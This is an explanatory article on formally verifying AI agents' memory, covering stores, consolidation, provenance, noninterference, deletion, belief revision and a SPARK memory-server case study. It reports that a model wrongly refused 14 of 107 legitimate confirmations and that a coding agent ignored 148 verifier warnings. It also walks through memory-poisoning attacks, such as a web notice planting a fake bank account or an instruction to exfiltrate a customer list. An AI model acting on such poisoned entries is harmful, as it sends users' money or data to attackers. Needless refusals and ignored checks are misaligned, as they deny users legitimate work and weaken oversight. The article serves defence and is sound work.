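# Formal verification of memory and learning in AI agents: what can be proved and how far it is practical

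## The parts of an agent's memory and what a formal proof can say

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a web page or sending a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. The model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers give the agent a memory by having it save notes in one session and read them in later ones. Some developers also keep training the model on the work it has done. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the proof covers, whereas a test shows this only for the cases tried.

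Memory makes proofs about an agent harder. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that an agent which resets after every task needs only a short safety argument: it behaves well if the current prompt is clean and the user has authorised the current tool calls (the model's requests that software do something). That argument fails once old notes can influence new actions, because the cause of today's action may lie in a session that ended months ago.

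### Where an agent keeps what it learns

Several current products store an agent's memory as plain text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a platform for hosted agents where a developer attaches a memory store to a session. The store appears as a directory in the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where its tools run, and the agent reads and edits the files with its ordinary file tools. Each store holds at most 10,000 text documents, each with its own path. For every change, the platform saves a version that can't be edited and keeps it for at least 30 days, so a developer can inspect it or copy it back. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the company's coding agent, Codex, keeps its notes in a folder on the user's computer.

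A memory entry goes through a cycle of four steps: writing, consolidation, retrieval and action. The agent can write an entry during a task, when it decides something is worth keeping, or afterwards. Codex, for example, waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then extracts notes from it in the background.

Consolidation rewrites older entries into new ones. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job in which a model reads a store together with up to 100 past session transcripts and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value. The job leaves the old store untouched, so a developer can review the new one and discard it. ChatGPT has a comparable background process. In the example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes an entry about a past trip after the dates pass.

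Retrieval brings some entries back into the text that the model reads before it acts. The agent may open a file when it needs one, as with Anthropic's *Memory tool*, or search software may pick the entries closest in meaning to the task. Researchers have studied this cycle unevenly. Ding and colleagues count 269 works that deal with retrieval and 27 that offer any way to roll back the effects of a bad record.

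An agent can also keep what it learns in the model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on the work of real users and says it produces a new checkpoint, a saved set of weights, every five hours. Someone who finds a bad entry in a memory store can read it and delete it, and the change log in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also records which agent and session wrote it. What an agent learns in its weights is harder to inspect or remove, because training spreads the effect of one example over many weights, none of which contains readable text. The same adjustment can also damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

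### A supplier's new bank account

Suppose a company's agent is comparing paper prices in March. It opens a web page with a notice that Harlow Paper, one of the company's suppliers, has moved to a new bank account ending in 4471. The agent saves a note of this. Its memory store already holds an older entry for Harlow, typed in by the user, with an account ending in 2093. A consolidation job detects the contradiction and merges the two entries, keeping the newer account number. In April the user writes "pay Harlow's invoice", and the agent retrieves the merged entry and sends the payment to 4471. If an attacker wrote the notice, the note was a poisoned entry and the company has lost the money.

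Security researchers describe very similar cases. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent paraphrases the page in a note, and weeks later a question about backups triggers the instruction. In a hypothetical scenario from Microsoft, based on cases that outside researchers reported to the company, hidden text in a shared document takes effect days after the assistant has read it.

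The Harlow note also contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for smuggled commands would not catch it. It states a plain fact in the same form as many true ones, and only its origin is a reason to suspect it. Origins tend to get lost when memories are summarised. Ding and colleagues observe that summarising turns many episodes with known sources into one summary with no known source.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. The notice caused the payment but was never good evidence for the account number. Whether an entry is true is therefore a separate question from its authority, meaning what it is allowed to cause. The number the user typed can have authority to direct a payment even if it is out of date, and the notice on the web page can lack that authority even if it is accurate.

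### Specification, invariant and trusted base

A specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do or never do. "The agent must not be fooled" does not qualify, because nobody could check a run of the program against it. A usable specification for payments would be:

whenever the agent calls pay(*a*) at time *t*, then *a* ∈ Typed(*t*) ∪ Approved(*t*)

Here Typed(*t*) is the set of account numbers the user has typed up to time *t*, and Approved(*t*) is the set the user has confirmed for payments on a screen showing the exact digits. For *PerMIT*, a design for agent memory, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove a general rule of this form that covers every value that reaches a sensitive tool.

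The exact wording of a specification determines which errors it allows. Under the rule that Jiang and colleagues prove, an approval is tied only to a value and a tool, so a user who once confirmed 4471 for a rent payment has also formally approved it for Harlow's invoice.

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps. Provers need invariants because knowing that a specification holds now is often not enough to prove that it will hold after the next step. Suppose the payment software skips the confirmation screen for any number in an entry labelled "trusted", and a web note was given that label by mistake. The specification still holds because no wrong payment has happened yet, but the next step can violate it.

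The proof also requires that every store entry labeled "trusted" contain exactly the text that the user typed or approved. An empty store satisfies this condition, and the prover then checks whether each operation preserves it. Saving text from a web page preserves it because the entry is labeled "web", and approval preserves it because the new entry contains exactly the text on the screen. Deletion also preserves it, but consolidation can break it. If the merged Harlow entry inherits "trusted" from the old number but its text contains the new one, the proof fails at that step, and the designer learns of the flaw before any attacker does. One repair is to give a merged entry the least trusted label among its sources, but the user then has to give an extra confirmation even when the entry still contains the number they typed.

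The trusted base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. In the Harlow case, it includes the code that labels text from the web as "web", the login that establishes who the user is, and the screen that displays the digits. All of Louck's guarantees assume that the software watching the memory assigns each entry its true origin from the channel it came through. If an attacker takes over a tool on the trusted list, that tool's output still gets a trusted label, and the proof does not protect against the attack. Jiang and colleagues assume that the display is faithful, and they treat a value as trusted once the user has approved it. The specification is therefore satisfied even if the user only glances at 4471 before pressing "accept" and loses the money.

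### Five kinds of evidence

Model checking starts from a simplified description of the system with a finite number of states. A program visits every state the system can reach and prints the path to any violation it finds, which for Harlow would be write, consolidate, retrieve, pay. The method is good at finding combinations of steps that designers overlook. Its results don't cover anything larger than the description, which has to stay small because the number of states grows quickly. If an entry can have one of four origins and the user either has or has not approved it, it has eight possible states. Three such entries have 512 combined states, and ten have more than a billion. Louck used three memory slots and at most two sessions. Model checking of this kind also does not check the real code, which may not match the description.

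A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, is software in which a person writes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and a small core program checks every step. The proof can use induction, as in the argument about labels above, so the conclusion can cover stores of any size and any number of sessions. Jiang and colleagues checked the single-user part of their theorems in Lean 4, for runs of unlimited length. Such a proof applies to the definitions written in the proof assistant and does not show that the deployed memory software behaves like them.

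Contracts narrow that gap by attaching the specification to the program code. The programmer writes down what must be true when a function starts and what the function guarantees when it ends, and a verifier tries to prove that the guarantee holds for all permitted inputs. For example, Anthropic documents an update operation in which the caller may supply a fingerprint of the text it last read, and the update takes effect only if the stored text still has that fingerprint. A contract would state that the text changes if the fingerprints match and stays the same otherwise. Anthropic's documentation describes this behaviour but does not prove it. A proof that the code meets its contract would not cover the compiler or the hardware, which usually belong to the trusted base, or any requirement missing from the contract.

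For the learned part, an analyst can prove bounds on a neural network's output. The analyst fixes the weights and a range of inputs, and an algorithm computes upper and lower limits on the output that hold everywhere in that range. For example, a single artificial neuron might score how suspicious a payment is by computing max(0, 2*u* − *v*), where *u* measures how unusual the amount is and *v* how familiar the payee is. If *u* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *v* between 0.1 and 0.3, the score must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the software stops every payment that scores above 0.4, it stops all payments in that range, including the ones nobody tested. Real networks repeat this calculation over many layers, and the limits usually get looser with each layer. The bound does not cover inputs outside the range or show whether the score is a good measure of fraud. It also holds only for the fixed weights,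 so the analyst has to recompute it after each training update.

Statistical certificates are based on testing a system on sampled cases, without examining its internals. If an agent handles 1,000 independent, randomly drawn cases without a failure, then with 95 per cent confidence its failure rate on cases of that kind is below about 0.3 per cent. The method works for a whole agent, including its language model, which none of the other four methods can currently do. But the guarantee covers only the average over cases drawn in the same way as the sample. It does not cover an attacker who finds one wording of the Harlow notice that works and uses it every time.

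### The code around the model and what the model will write

Two theorems might each seem to protect the payment to Harlow. The first is that the payment software never sends money to an account number the user has not typed or approved. The second is that the language model never asks to pay an attacker's account.

One can prove the theorem about the software by treating the model as a source of arbitrary requests. Before any money moves, the software looks up whatever number the model produced. Jiang and colleagues prove their theorems in this form, for any strategy an agent might follow when it uses the memory. In their design, the model that plans the work receives an opaque handle, a reference that stands in for the text of the web note, and passes the handle to the payment tool without reading the note. The software then shows the user the exact digits and where they came from.

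Microsoft recommends the same division of labour, with deterministic systems outside the model enforcing memory boundaries, and some deployed controls already work this way. When a developer attaches a store as read-only, Anthropic's filesystem rejects any write, even if a web page has persuaded the model to attempt one. Codex has a setting that prevents conversations that used web search or outside tools from producing memories. This setting would block the Harlow note, but it would also keep the agent from remembering anything useful it found on the web. An engineer could specify either control in a line or two and then try to prove that the code meets the specification.

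The theorem about the model is harder to prove because a large model's request depends on billions of weights and on every word of its input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible notes of 1,000 pieces each, and no simple numerical range contains exactly those that give false notice about a bank account.

Even unlimited computing power would leave a problem with the specification itself. Suppose Harlow has changed banks and published the notice. Now suppose instead that an attacker has published an identical notice. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to request the payment, though paying is right only in the first. A theorem about how the model responds to its input cannot distinguish the two cases. Doing so requires information from outside the text, such as a telephone call to Harlow.

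The provable rule therefore leaves the hard decision to whoever confirms the request. Jiang and colleagues also tested language models in that role, but they could only measure how well the models did, not prove it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked its own requests, they observed no successful attack, but it wrongly refused 14 of 107 legitimate confirmations.

The rule does offer some protection when a number comes from the agent's weights. If the agent had learned 4471 through training, the store would contain no entry to label, so the invariant about labels would hold but would not help. The payment software would still find the number in neither set and ask the user. It would not check the number if the user merely asked the agent for Harlow's account number and then typed the answer into the bank's website. Louck excludes misleading answers of that kind from the guarantee.

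## Which properties of a changing memory can be specified

The payment rule for Harlow restricts one kind of action. A memory that changes over months needs more requirements, and they are hard to write down. The developer of memcp, memory software for agents, reports difficulty finding properties to prove.

The candidate properties differ in what an inspector would need to detect a violation. Some require only the record of a single run (everything the system does from its start onwards). Others require a comparison of two runs, or a count over many. For a few, nobody can say exactly what would count as a violation.

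### A history that only grows

A log is append-only if nothing already in it ever changes or disappears. If H(*t*) is the log at time *t*, then:

H(*s*) is a prefix of H(*t*) whenever *s* ≤ *t*

In the Harlow case, the user's entry with 2093 and the web note with 4471 both stay in the log after consolidation merges them, so the company can later find out where 4471 came from. This property can be stated exactly, and it concerns only one run at a time. An engineer proves it by showing that the software can change the log only by adding a record at the end.

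Such a proof does not cover edits that an attacker or administrator makes directly to the database. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) uses cryptography to expose those edits, though it cannot prevent them. The system adjusts a score that governs how readily it retrieves each entry. Every record of an adjustment contains a digital signature and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the record before it. If an attacker alters an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next record. The attacker could recompute the later fingerprints, but would also need the private key to sign the altered records. In Saidi's tests, a signed change took about 5 milliseconds and 966 bytes. A chain of this kind does not by itself reveal that someone has deleted its newest records, so an auditor also needs a copy of the latest fingerprint, stored elsewhere.

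Saidi separates four properties that are easy to confuse. Retention means that an entry and the evidence about it stay in the store. Authorization means that only one designated component may change the score. Integrity means that any other change can be detected. Truth means that the entry matches the world, which cryptography cannot establish. A correctly signed note that Harlow's account ends in 4471 has the first three properties but may still be false.

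### Entries that go out of date

Suppose Harlow really does close account 2093 on 1 April and the user records this. A specification of validity in time would be:

if the agent acts on entry *m* at time *t*, then start(*m*) ≤ *t* < end(*m*), and no recorded entry replaces *m*

This property is also exact, and checking it needs one run. It is independent of provenance, since the 2093 entry still has a perfect origin after 1 April. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the shared plans. The returning agent receives an old entry only if it has permission to see the entry and the entry is still valid, applies to the task and has a recorded source. In the paper's example, a booking confirmation remains authentic after someone cancels the booking.

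The specification only covers changes that someone has recorded as a date or a replacement. If the user merely mentions that another firm has bought Harlow, nothing marks the account as closed. In such cases, TRACE uses a language model to find later events that undermine an entry and then to judge each pair of entry and event. On STALE Type II, a benchmark of these unannounced changes, TRACE scored 52 per cent with a Qwen model, against 30 per cent for the best simpler method, and 89 per cent with a Gemini model, against 70 per cent. It had no consistent advantage on Memora, a benchmark where the replacements are explicit. Ordinary database rules already handle the part of validity that can be stated exactly, and the rest depends on how well the model judges.

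More of a memory's correct behavior can be specified exactly if the memory records which entries depend on which others. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes StateGraph, a memory that does this. An entry then counts as valid only while every entry it depends on is valid. If a plan to pay April's invoice to account 2093 depends on the entry for that account, closing the account also invalidates the plan. But StateGraph has to recover the dependencies from past conversations, and if it misses this one, the plan still counts as valid after the account is closed.

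### Authority that consolidation cannot raise

A merged entry could take the least trusted label among its sources, at the price of extra confirmations. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, reduce that price by applying the rule to each claim inside an entry:

auth(*q*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* ∈ supp(*q*) }

Here *q* is a claim such as an account number, and supp(*q*) is the set of observations that support it. The function auth ranks authority, with web content near the bottom and anything the user has confirmed near the top. In the merged Harlow entry, only the web notice supports 4471, so the agent cannot use that number to direct a payment. If the user typed Harlow's postal address, the address keeps its higher authority even though it is in the same entry.

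The one exception is an endorsement, an explicit decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted. Xu and colleagues tie each endorsement to a user, a target, a class of risk and a scope. A narrow scope could stop an approval of 4471 for the rent from also covering Harlow's invoice, but the version they tested records only whether the user confirmed.

The rule can be stated exactly for one run if the run's record contains the labels and the supporting sources. Xu and colleagues sketch a proof that their software enforces it for high-risk actions. Like Louck, they assume that the platform assigns the labels and that the model cannot write them. In their tests of faulty labels, no unauthorised high-risk action got through when provenance was missing from 20 per cent of cases, but the success rate of legitimate actions fell to 81 per cent. When they forged 10 per cent of the confirmations, 8.8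 per cent of attacks succeeded.

A single ranking is also too crude for some sources. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user wants to book it. They therefore define authority as a set of permitted uses. The requirement is then that an entry appears to permit only uses that its source permits.

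Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, measures how often consolidation breaks this requirement. It contains 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history the user states a claim, and in the other the same claim comes from a source that cannot authorise the later action. Zhan and colleagues ran seven consolidation methods with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, consolidation gave some claims more authority than their source allowed, and in the other the consolidator stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average the consolidators dropped 74 per cent of the unauthorised claims, but they raised the authority of about two thirds of those they kept.

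Each model then received a remembered claim and a task in which acting on the claim was right under one of the two histories and forbidden under the other. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| What the model received | Forbidden action taken | Permitted action taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
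| The claim, labelled by the least trusted source in the whole history | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with its correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Given only the claim, the models could not distinguish the two histories. The fourth row shows a problem for proofs. A consolidator rewrites many sources at once, and software cannot directly determine which of them supports a given claim. Treating every source as support is safe, but here it also blocked nearly all the useful actions.

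More selective labels require judging which source matters, and Zhan and colleagues had a language model do this. In a test of the whole process, from history to action, the predicted labels cut forbidden actions from 59 of 350 to none, while permitted actions went from 139 to 140. This is a good experimental result, but a proof would have to take the predicted labels as given.

### Comparing two runs

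The payment rule has a gap that can't be found by checking a single run. Suppose the user has typed 2093 as Harlow's account and 5120 as that of another supplier, Birch. A web page claims that the two firms now share Birch's account, and the agent pays Harlow's invoice to 5120. The rule holds because the user typed 5120. Showing that the page caused the agent to pay 5120 requires comparing this run with another in which the page was different.

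Noninterference is the property that two runs differing only in untrusted data behave identically. For payments:

for all runs *r* and *r*′, if Trusted(*r*) = Trusted(*r*′), then Pay(*r*) = Pay(*r*′)

Trusted(*r*) is everything the user types or approves during the run, and Pay(*r*) is the list of payments. The agent pays 5120 with the page and 2093 without it, so the pair of runs violates the property. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. Researchers often use it for secrecy, as in *Verifying Relational Properties using Trace Logic* (2019), where two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs whatever the secret values are.

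*Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes how to check such a property by comparing two copies of the system. The verifier gives both copies the same trusted inputs and searches for a state in which their payments differ.

A language model complicates this because it usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when all their inputs are the same. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) discusses a weaker form, generalized noninterference, that allows for randomness. Applied to payments, it requires that for any runs *r* and *r*′ some third run exists with the trusted data and payments of *r* and the untrusted data of *r*′. Two copies are no longer enough, because the verifier has to find the third run. Generalized noninterference also ignores probabilities, so a web page could raise the chance of a wrong payment from one in a thousand to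 nine in ten without violating it. A designer can avoid this by comparing only runs that use the same random numbers.

Noninterference makes sense for selected actions such as payments, with the user's approvals counted as trusted input. It would be useless if applied to everything an agent does, since an agent comparing paper prices has to let web pages affect its answer.

Separation between users has the same form, with another customer's data in place of the untrusted data. *MMLA* (2026) proves a version for a shared memory system:

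Obs<sub>B</sub>(T<sub>A</sub>(*M*)) = Obs<sub>B</sub>(*M*)

*M* is the memory, T<sub>A</sub> is any permitted operation by customer A, and Obs<sub>B</sub> is what customer B can observe. If another company's agent stores the false notice about Harlow, the first company's agent still sees exactly what it saw before. The proof works because each customer has a fixed partition and no customer's operations reach outside it, though fixed partitions can waste space. The theorem counts only the stored rows that B may read as observable, so it doesn't rule out a leak through response times.

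Engineers can make this argument without assuming anything about the model. In the design in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), the login determines the customer and no tool has a parameter for choosing one, so even an attacker who fully controls the model cannot express a request for another customer's data. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) points out that the separation must also cover background work. A consolidation job that read both companies' stores could mix their data without a request from either agent.

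### Deletion that reaches the summaries

Suppose the user tells the agent to forget the web note about 4471. If the specification only requires that the note itself be gone, the merged entry can keep the number. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measured this effect and found that, for the summaries, deleting only the original record was statistically indistinguishable from deleting nothing. Many memory systems only lower an old entry's rank instead of deleting it, and Ding and colleagues observe that the right query can still retrieve it.

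*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion so that it also removes every message derived from the deleted content. In symbols, with *x* → *y* meaning that the system used *x* to produce *y*:

after delete(*x*), the store contains neither *x* nor any *y* reachable from *x* by a chain of arrows

The requirement that deleting an entry also deletes everything derived from it can be specified exactly if the system has recorded every derivation, and it can be checked on a single run. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a system that encrypts each entry and calculates a derived entry's key from the keys of its sources, so destroying one source's key makes all its descendants unreadable. An attacker with every file and all current keys recovered all 35 test secrets after ordinary deletion and none under this scheme. But because a summary usually has many sources, deleting a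 few entries can erase much of the derived memory. When each summary drew on more than a hundred conversation turns, forgetting 1 per cent of the turns erased 74.8 per cent of the derived memories.

Encryption also eases the conflict between deletion and an append-only log. Saidi's system allows deletion only by destroying the whole store. If the records were encrypted, the system could keep them all in the log and destroy the keys to the ones it needs to delete.

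Another definition of deletion compares two runs. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) pairs a world in which the agent never saw some information with one in which it saw the information and then deleted it. Complete deletion would make the two indistinguishable from then on. This differs from removing all descendants. In the Harlow case, removing the merged entry may leave the store with no account number for Harlow, whereas an agent that never saw the notice would still have 2093. To match that agent, the system has to restore the older entry or rebuild the summary from the remaining sources.

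Both definitions are exact for a store with complete records. *AfterDeleteBench* found no recoverable information after deletion that followed provenance, but it tested this in a deliberately simple memory where every derivation was known. Certified unlearning states a similar comparison in terms of probabilities for information that training has stored in a model's weights.

### Rates, and properties with no exact statement

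Some requirements only make sense as rates. For example, in at least 99 per cent of payment requests drawn at random from the company's traffic, retrieval should return the current Harlow entry:

Pr<sub>*x*∼*D*</sub>[retrieval succeeds on *x*] ≥ 0.99

The statement is exact once someone has fixed *D*, the distribution of requests. As with any statistical certificate, the test cases must also come from *D*. Saidi, for example, planted 500 poisoned passages aimed at 100 questions, and none appeared among the top five results for any question. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate extends to 3.7 per cent. However, he had calibrated the detector on the same material, so the result is weak evidence about new attacks. In AuthMem-Bench, no forbidden actions occurred in 350 cases. That would put the rate below about 0.9 per cent if the cases were independent, but each base conversation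 supplied seven of them.

Relevance, faithful summarising and truth cannot be specified exactly, so a designer can only replace them with something weaker. Designers often replace relevance with closeness between the lists of numbers that represent two texts, which a program can calculate but which sometimes ranks a useless entry first. For faithfulness, they could require every account number in a summary to appear in one of its sources. The merged Harlow entry passes that test, and so would a summary that reversed the notice by stating that Harlow had moved from 4471 to 2093. Nothing inside the store can substitute for truth, for the same reason that the model cannot tell a genuine notice from an identical false one.

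### Belief revision as a ready-made specification

None of these properties determines which account number to keep when two entries conflict. Logicians have studied this question, and their standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of statements and everything that follows from them. Revision adds a new statement and removes old ones where necessary to avoid a contradiction.

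Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, list eight postulates that a rational revision should satisfy. The main ones are:

- Success: the agent believes the new statement afterwards.
- Inclusion: it believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new statement together.
- Vacuity: if the new statement doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all.
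- Consistency: the result contains no contradiction, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: two logically equivalent wordings have the same effect.

Suppose the agent believes that Harlow's account ends in 2093, that Harlow has only one account, and that Harlow's office is in Leeds. The agent is then told that Harlow's account ends in 4471. Adding this to its beliefs would produce a contradiction, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Success requires the agent to accept 4471, so consistency requires it to give up either 2093 or the belief that Harlow has only one account.

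The postulates allow both choices, so the designer has to rank how firmly the agent holds each belief. The agent drops 2093 if the belief in a single account ranks higher, and concludes that Harlow has two accounts if the number the user typed ranks higher. It accepts 4471 either way. The postulates even permit an agent to discard all its old beliefs, including its belief about the office in Leeds, whenever new information contradicts one of them.

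Success is a reasonable rule when an agent's new information is reliable. When inputs may be hostile, the rule means that the agent will believe an attacker's latest claim. A designer can keep the rule but have the agent record a report of the claim instead of the claim itself, such as "a web page claimed in March that Harlow's account ends in 4471". The agent can safely believe this report, but needs an endorsement before it treats the number as Harlow's. Logicians have also studied revisions that may reject new information. These need a criterion for rejection, and the obvious one for an agent's memory is the authority of the source.

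Another objection is that AGM belief sets are infinite. An agent that believes the account ends in 2093 also believes that the account ends in 2093 or it is raining, and so on for any other statement. Programs therefore work with a belief base, a finite list of explicit statements. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to implement in real agents. However, what revision removes from a base depends on how consolidation has divided the entries. If one entry holds both Harlow's account and the name of its contact, giving up the account can lose the contact too. Two separate entries would have kept it. Revision can also be slow. Almeida and Casals note that AGM operations are co-NP-complete in general, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

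The eight postulates barely restrict how the ranking changes from one revision to the next, so Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for repeated revision in 1997. Under one of them, if a later statement contradicts an earlier one, the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have after receiving only the later one. So if the user corrects 4471 back to 2093, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if the false notice had never arrived, much as in the two-run definition of deletion. But if an attacker's notice arrived after the user's correction, it would erase the correction's effect in the same way.

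Some designers already apply the theory to agent memory. Kumiho, a store covered in the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), combines revision with an append-only history by keeping every version of an entry unchanged and moving a tag to the current one. But *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may also be stored in its summaries, in the text it has just retrieved and in the model's weights.

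## Verifying the code that stores and returns memories

The rules about labels in the previous section help only if the memory software works. If it returns Birch's account number in answer to a question about Harlow, the agent may pay the wrong company. Most of this software is ordinary code with no neural network in it, so engineers can verify it with methods decades older than language models.

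A recent example is memcp, a memory server for AI agents that Anthony Aiello built as a personal project. Aiello is a product manager at AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification. AdaCore's *memcp* (2026) is his own account of the project, so its figures are self-reported.

The server keeps the conversations from all of a user's projects and machines in one database. When a session starts, the agent receives a headline of about 100 characters for each of the project's five latest sessions. It can then request a summary of one of them, and then the original words. Aiello first wrote memcp in Python and used it for months. He then had an AI agent translate it into SPARK while he reviewed the results. The agent wrote all the code, and the translation took just over a week of part-time work.

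### Contracts and the Silver level

The two parts of a SPARK contract are the precondition, for the start of a function, and the postcondition, for its end. Suppose a function called Save calls another one, Shorten, which cuts a headline to size. The contract for Shorten might be:

precondition: the text is not empty<br>
postcondition: the result has between 1 and 100 characters

When the verifier checks Save, it has to prove that the text is not empty when Save calls Shorten. It can then assume that the result has at most 100 characters, without looking at how Shorten works. When it checks Shorten, it assumes the text is not empty and has to prove the postcondition. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. It keeps proofs manageable in large programs because the verifier handles one function at a time. Someone who rewrites the body of Shorten without changing its contract doesn't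 have to prove Save again.

AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* distinguishes five levels of use. The right-hand column gives an example of each for an agent's memory.

| Level | What the analysis establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code is valid SPARK | The store avoids features that the verifier can't analyse |
| Bronze | Correct initialisation and data flow | The store never reads a label before setting it |
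| Silver | No run-time errors | A long note never overflows the space set aside for it |
| Gold | Key integrity properties | Saving a note never changes an older one |
| Platinum | All functional requirements | A search returns exactly the entries its specification describes |

Almost everything in memcp outside three external libraries reached Silver. That rules out run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow or writing past the end of a buffer, which attackers often exploit by sending malformed text. The developer doesn't have to write a specification for this, because the language definition already determines what counts as a run-time error. AdaCore warns that the guarantee doesn't cover functions a programmer has told the verifier to skip. Aiello reports that he added no unproved assumptions inside the SPARK code and dismissed no failed check as a false alarm.

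Silver does not show that the memory returns the right entries. A search function could pass even if it always returned nothing, or if it answered every question about Harlow with Birch's account number.

To reach Gold, the developer has to state what the program should do. Typical Gold properties, according to AdaCore, are conditions on the data that hold throughout a run and limits on how the program may move from one state to another. (Aiello uses "Gold" more loosely, for functional correctness in general.) For memcp, he suggests proving that a search within a project stays within it:

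for every entry *e* that search(*q*, *p*) returns, project(*e*) = *p*

Here *q* is the question and *p* is the project. The rule could apply only when the agent names a project, because memcp searches all projects by default. It also doesn't guarantee full confidentiality, because entries from another project might still affect the order of the results. Ruling that out would require comparing two runs, as with noninterference.

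### A wrong contract at the boundary

memcp relies on libraries outside the proof for much of its work. SQLite, a database written in C, stores the entries, and an extension called sqlite-vec searches them by meaning. A Rust library called candle runs the small neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers for this search. Another Rust library, tiny_http, receives the agents' requests. The verifier can't check the code inside any of these libraries, so somebody has to write a contract by hand for each library function that memcp calls, and the verifier accepts that contract without proof.

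The function Changes, which memcp uses to query SQLite about changes to the database, shows how this can go wrong. The agent declared only that Changes takes a database connection and returns a whole number. In SPARK, a function declared this way always gives the same output for the same input. The connection stays the same from one call to the next, so the verifier could conclude that Changes always returns the same number.

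Suppose the program calls Changes twice, some time apart, and reloads its list of headlines only if the two numbers differ. The wrong declaration implies that they never differ, and so that the reloading code never runs. The verifier then accepts this code whatever it contains, because code that never runs can't cause an error. But the database does change, and the code does run. If it writes past the end of a buffer, memcp fails in a way that the proof had apparently ruled out. Logicians call such an analysis unsound, meaning that it can "prove" something false, in this case because one premise is wrong even though every step of the reasoning is valid.

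Aiello fixed the declaration by introducing a name, DBMS, for everything SQLite keeps on its side of the boundary. He marked DBMS as something other programs can change at any time and declared that Changes reads it, so the verifier no longer treats two calls to Changes as equal. The agent could not work this out without his help. The verifier had printed warnings about such declarations, but the agent ignored them by default, and 148 had accumulated before Aiello went through them and brought the number to zero.

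Even a careful contract at this boundary remains part of the trusted base. For example, the contract for closing a database connection states that the program's reference to the connection is empty afterwards. Aiello checked this by reading the few lines of C and by having his tests check it each time the function ran. With this contract, the verifier can prove that memcp closes every connection it opens.

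The proof has to be repeated as developers change the code, so every proposed change to memcp triggers a new proof, and any unproved check blocks the change. A full proof takes about 23 minutes on GitHub's servers and about two on Aiello's own machine. He worried that people would switch off a check that made them wait 23 minutes, so he had the server reuse earlier results for parts that had not changed. This cuts the time to under a minute when there is nothing new to prove, and to a few minutes for most changes. Reusing the stored results adds them to the trusted base, so a nightly job deletes them and proves everything again.

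### An error that no contract covered

To check whether the SPARK version behaved like the Python one, Aiello used a small program that passed each request to both and compared the answers. One harmless difference was that Python cut headlines after 100 characters and SPARK after 100 bytes, which comes out shorter when a headline contains a dash.

The other difference was serious. The candle library had a default setting that padded every piece of text to 128 tokens (word pieces) before turning it into numbers, and the Python version did no such padding. Programs usually compare two lists of numbers **a** and **b** by their cosine similarity:

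cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The two versions of memcp should have produced a similarity of 1 for the same text, but they produced 0.31 for short texts and up to 0.9 for medium ones. If Aiello had switched to the new version without this test, the agent's searches would have become much worse with no error message.

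The Silver proof could not have caught the mistake, because padding a text causes no run-time error. A Gold proof would probably have missed it too, because the fault lay in how memcp had configured candle, and any contract about candle's output would have been another unproved assumption. The comparison worked because Aiello already had a version he trusted, which developers of new memory systems usually lack. Similarity search also makes mistakes even when its settings are right.

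### Stores that survive a crash

Developers could shrink the trusted base by replacing SQLite with storage that somebody has verified. The hardest part of such a proof concerns crashes. Suppose a consolidation job deletes the two old Harlow entries and then writes the merged one. If the power fails in between, all three may be gone. A specification for crash safety would be:

after a restart, the store contains either both old entries or the merged one, and never a mixture or nothing

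Storage software usually achieves this with a write-ahead log. It first writes a list of all the intended changes to a separate area of the disk, followed by a mark that the list is complete, and then changes the entries themselves. After a crash, a recovery program carries out the whole list if the mark is there and discards the list if it isn't. The power can also fail during recovery, so a proof has to cover any number of crashes in a row.

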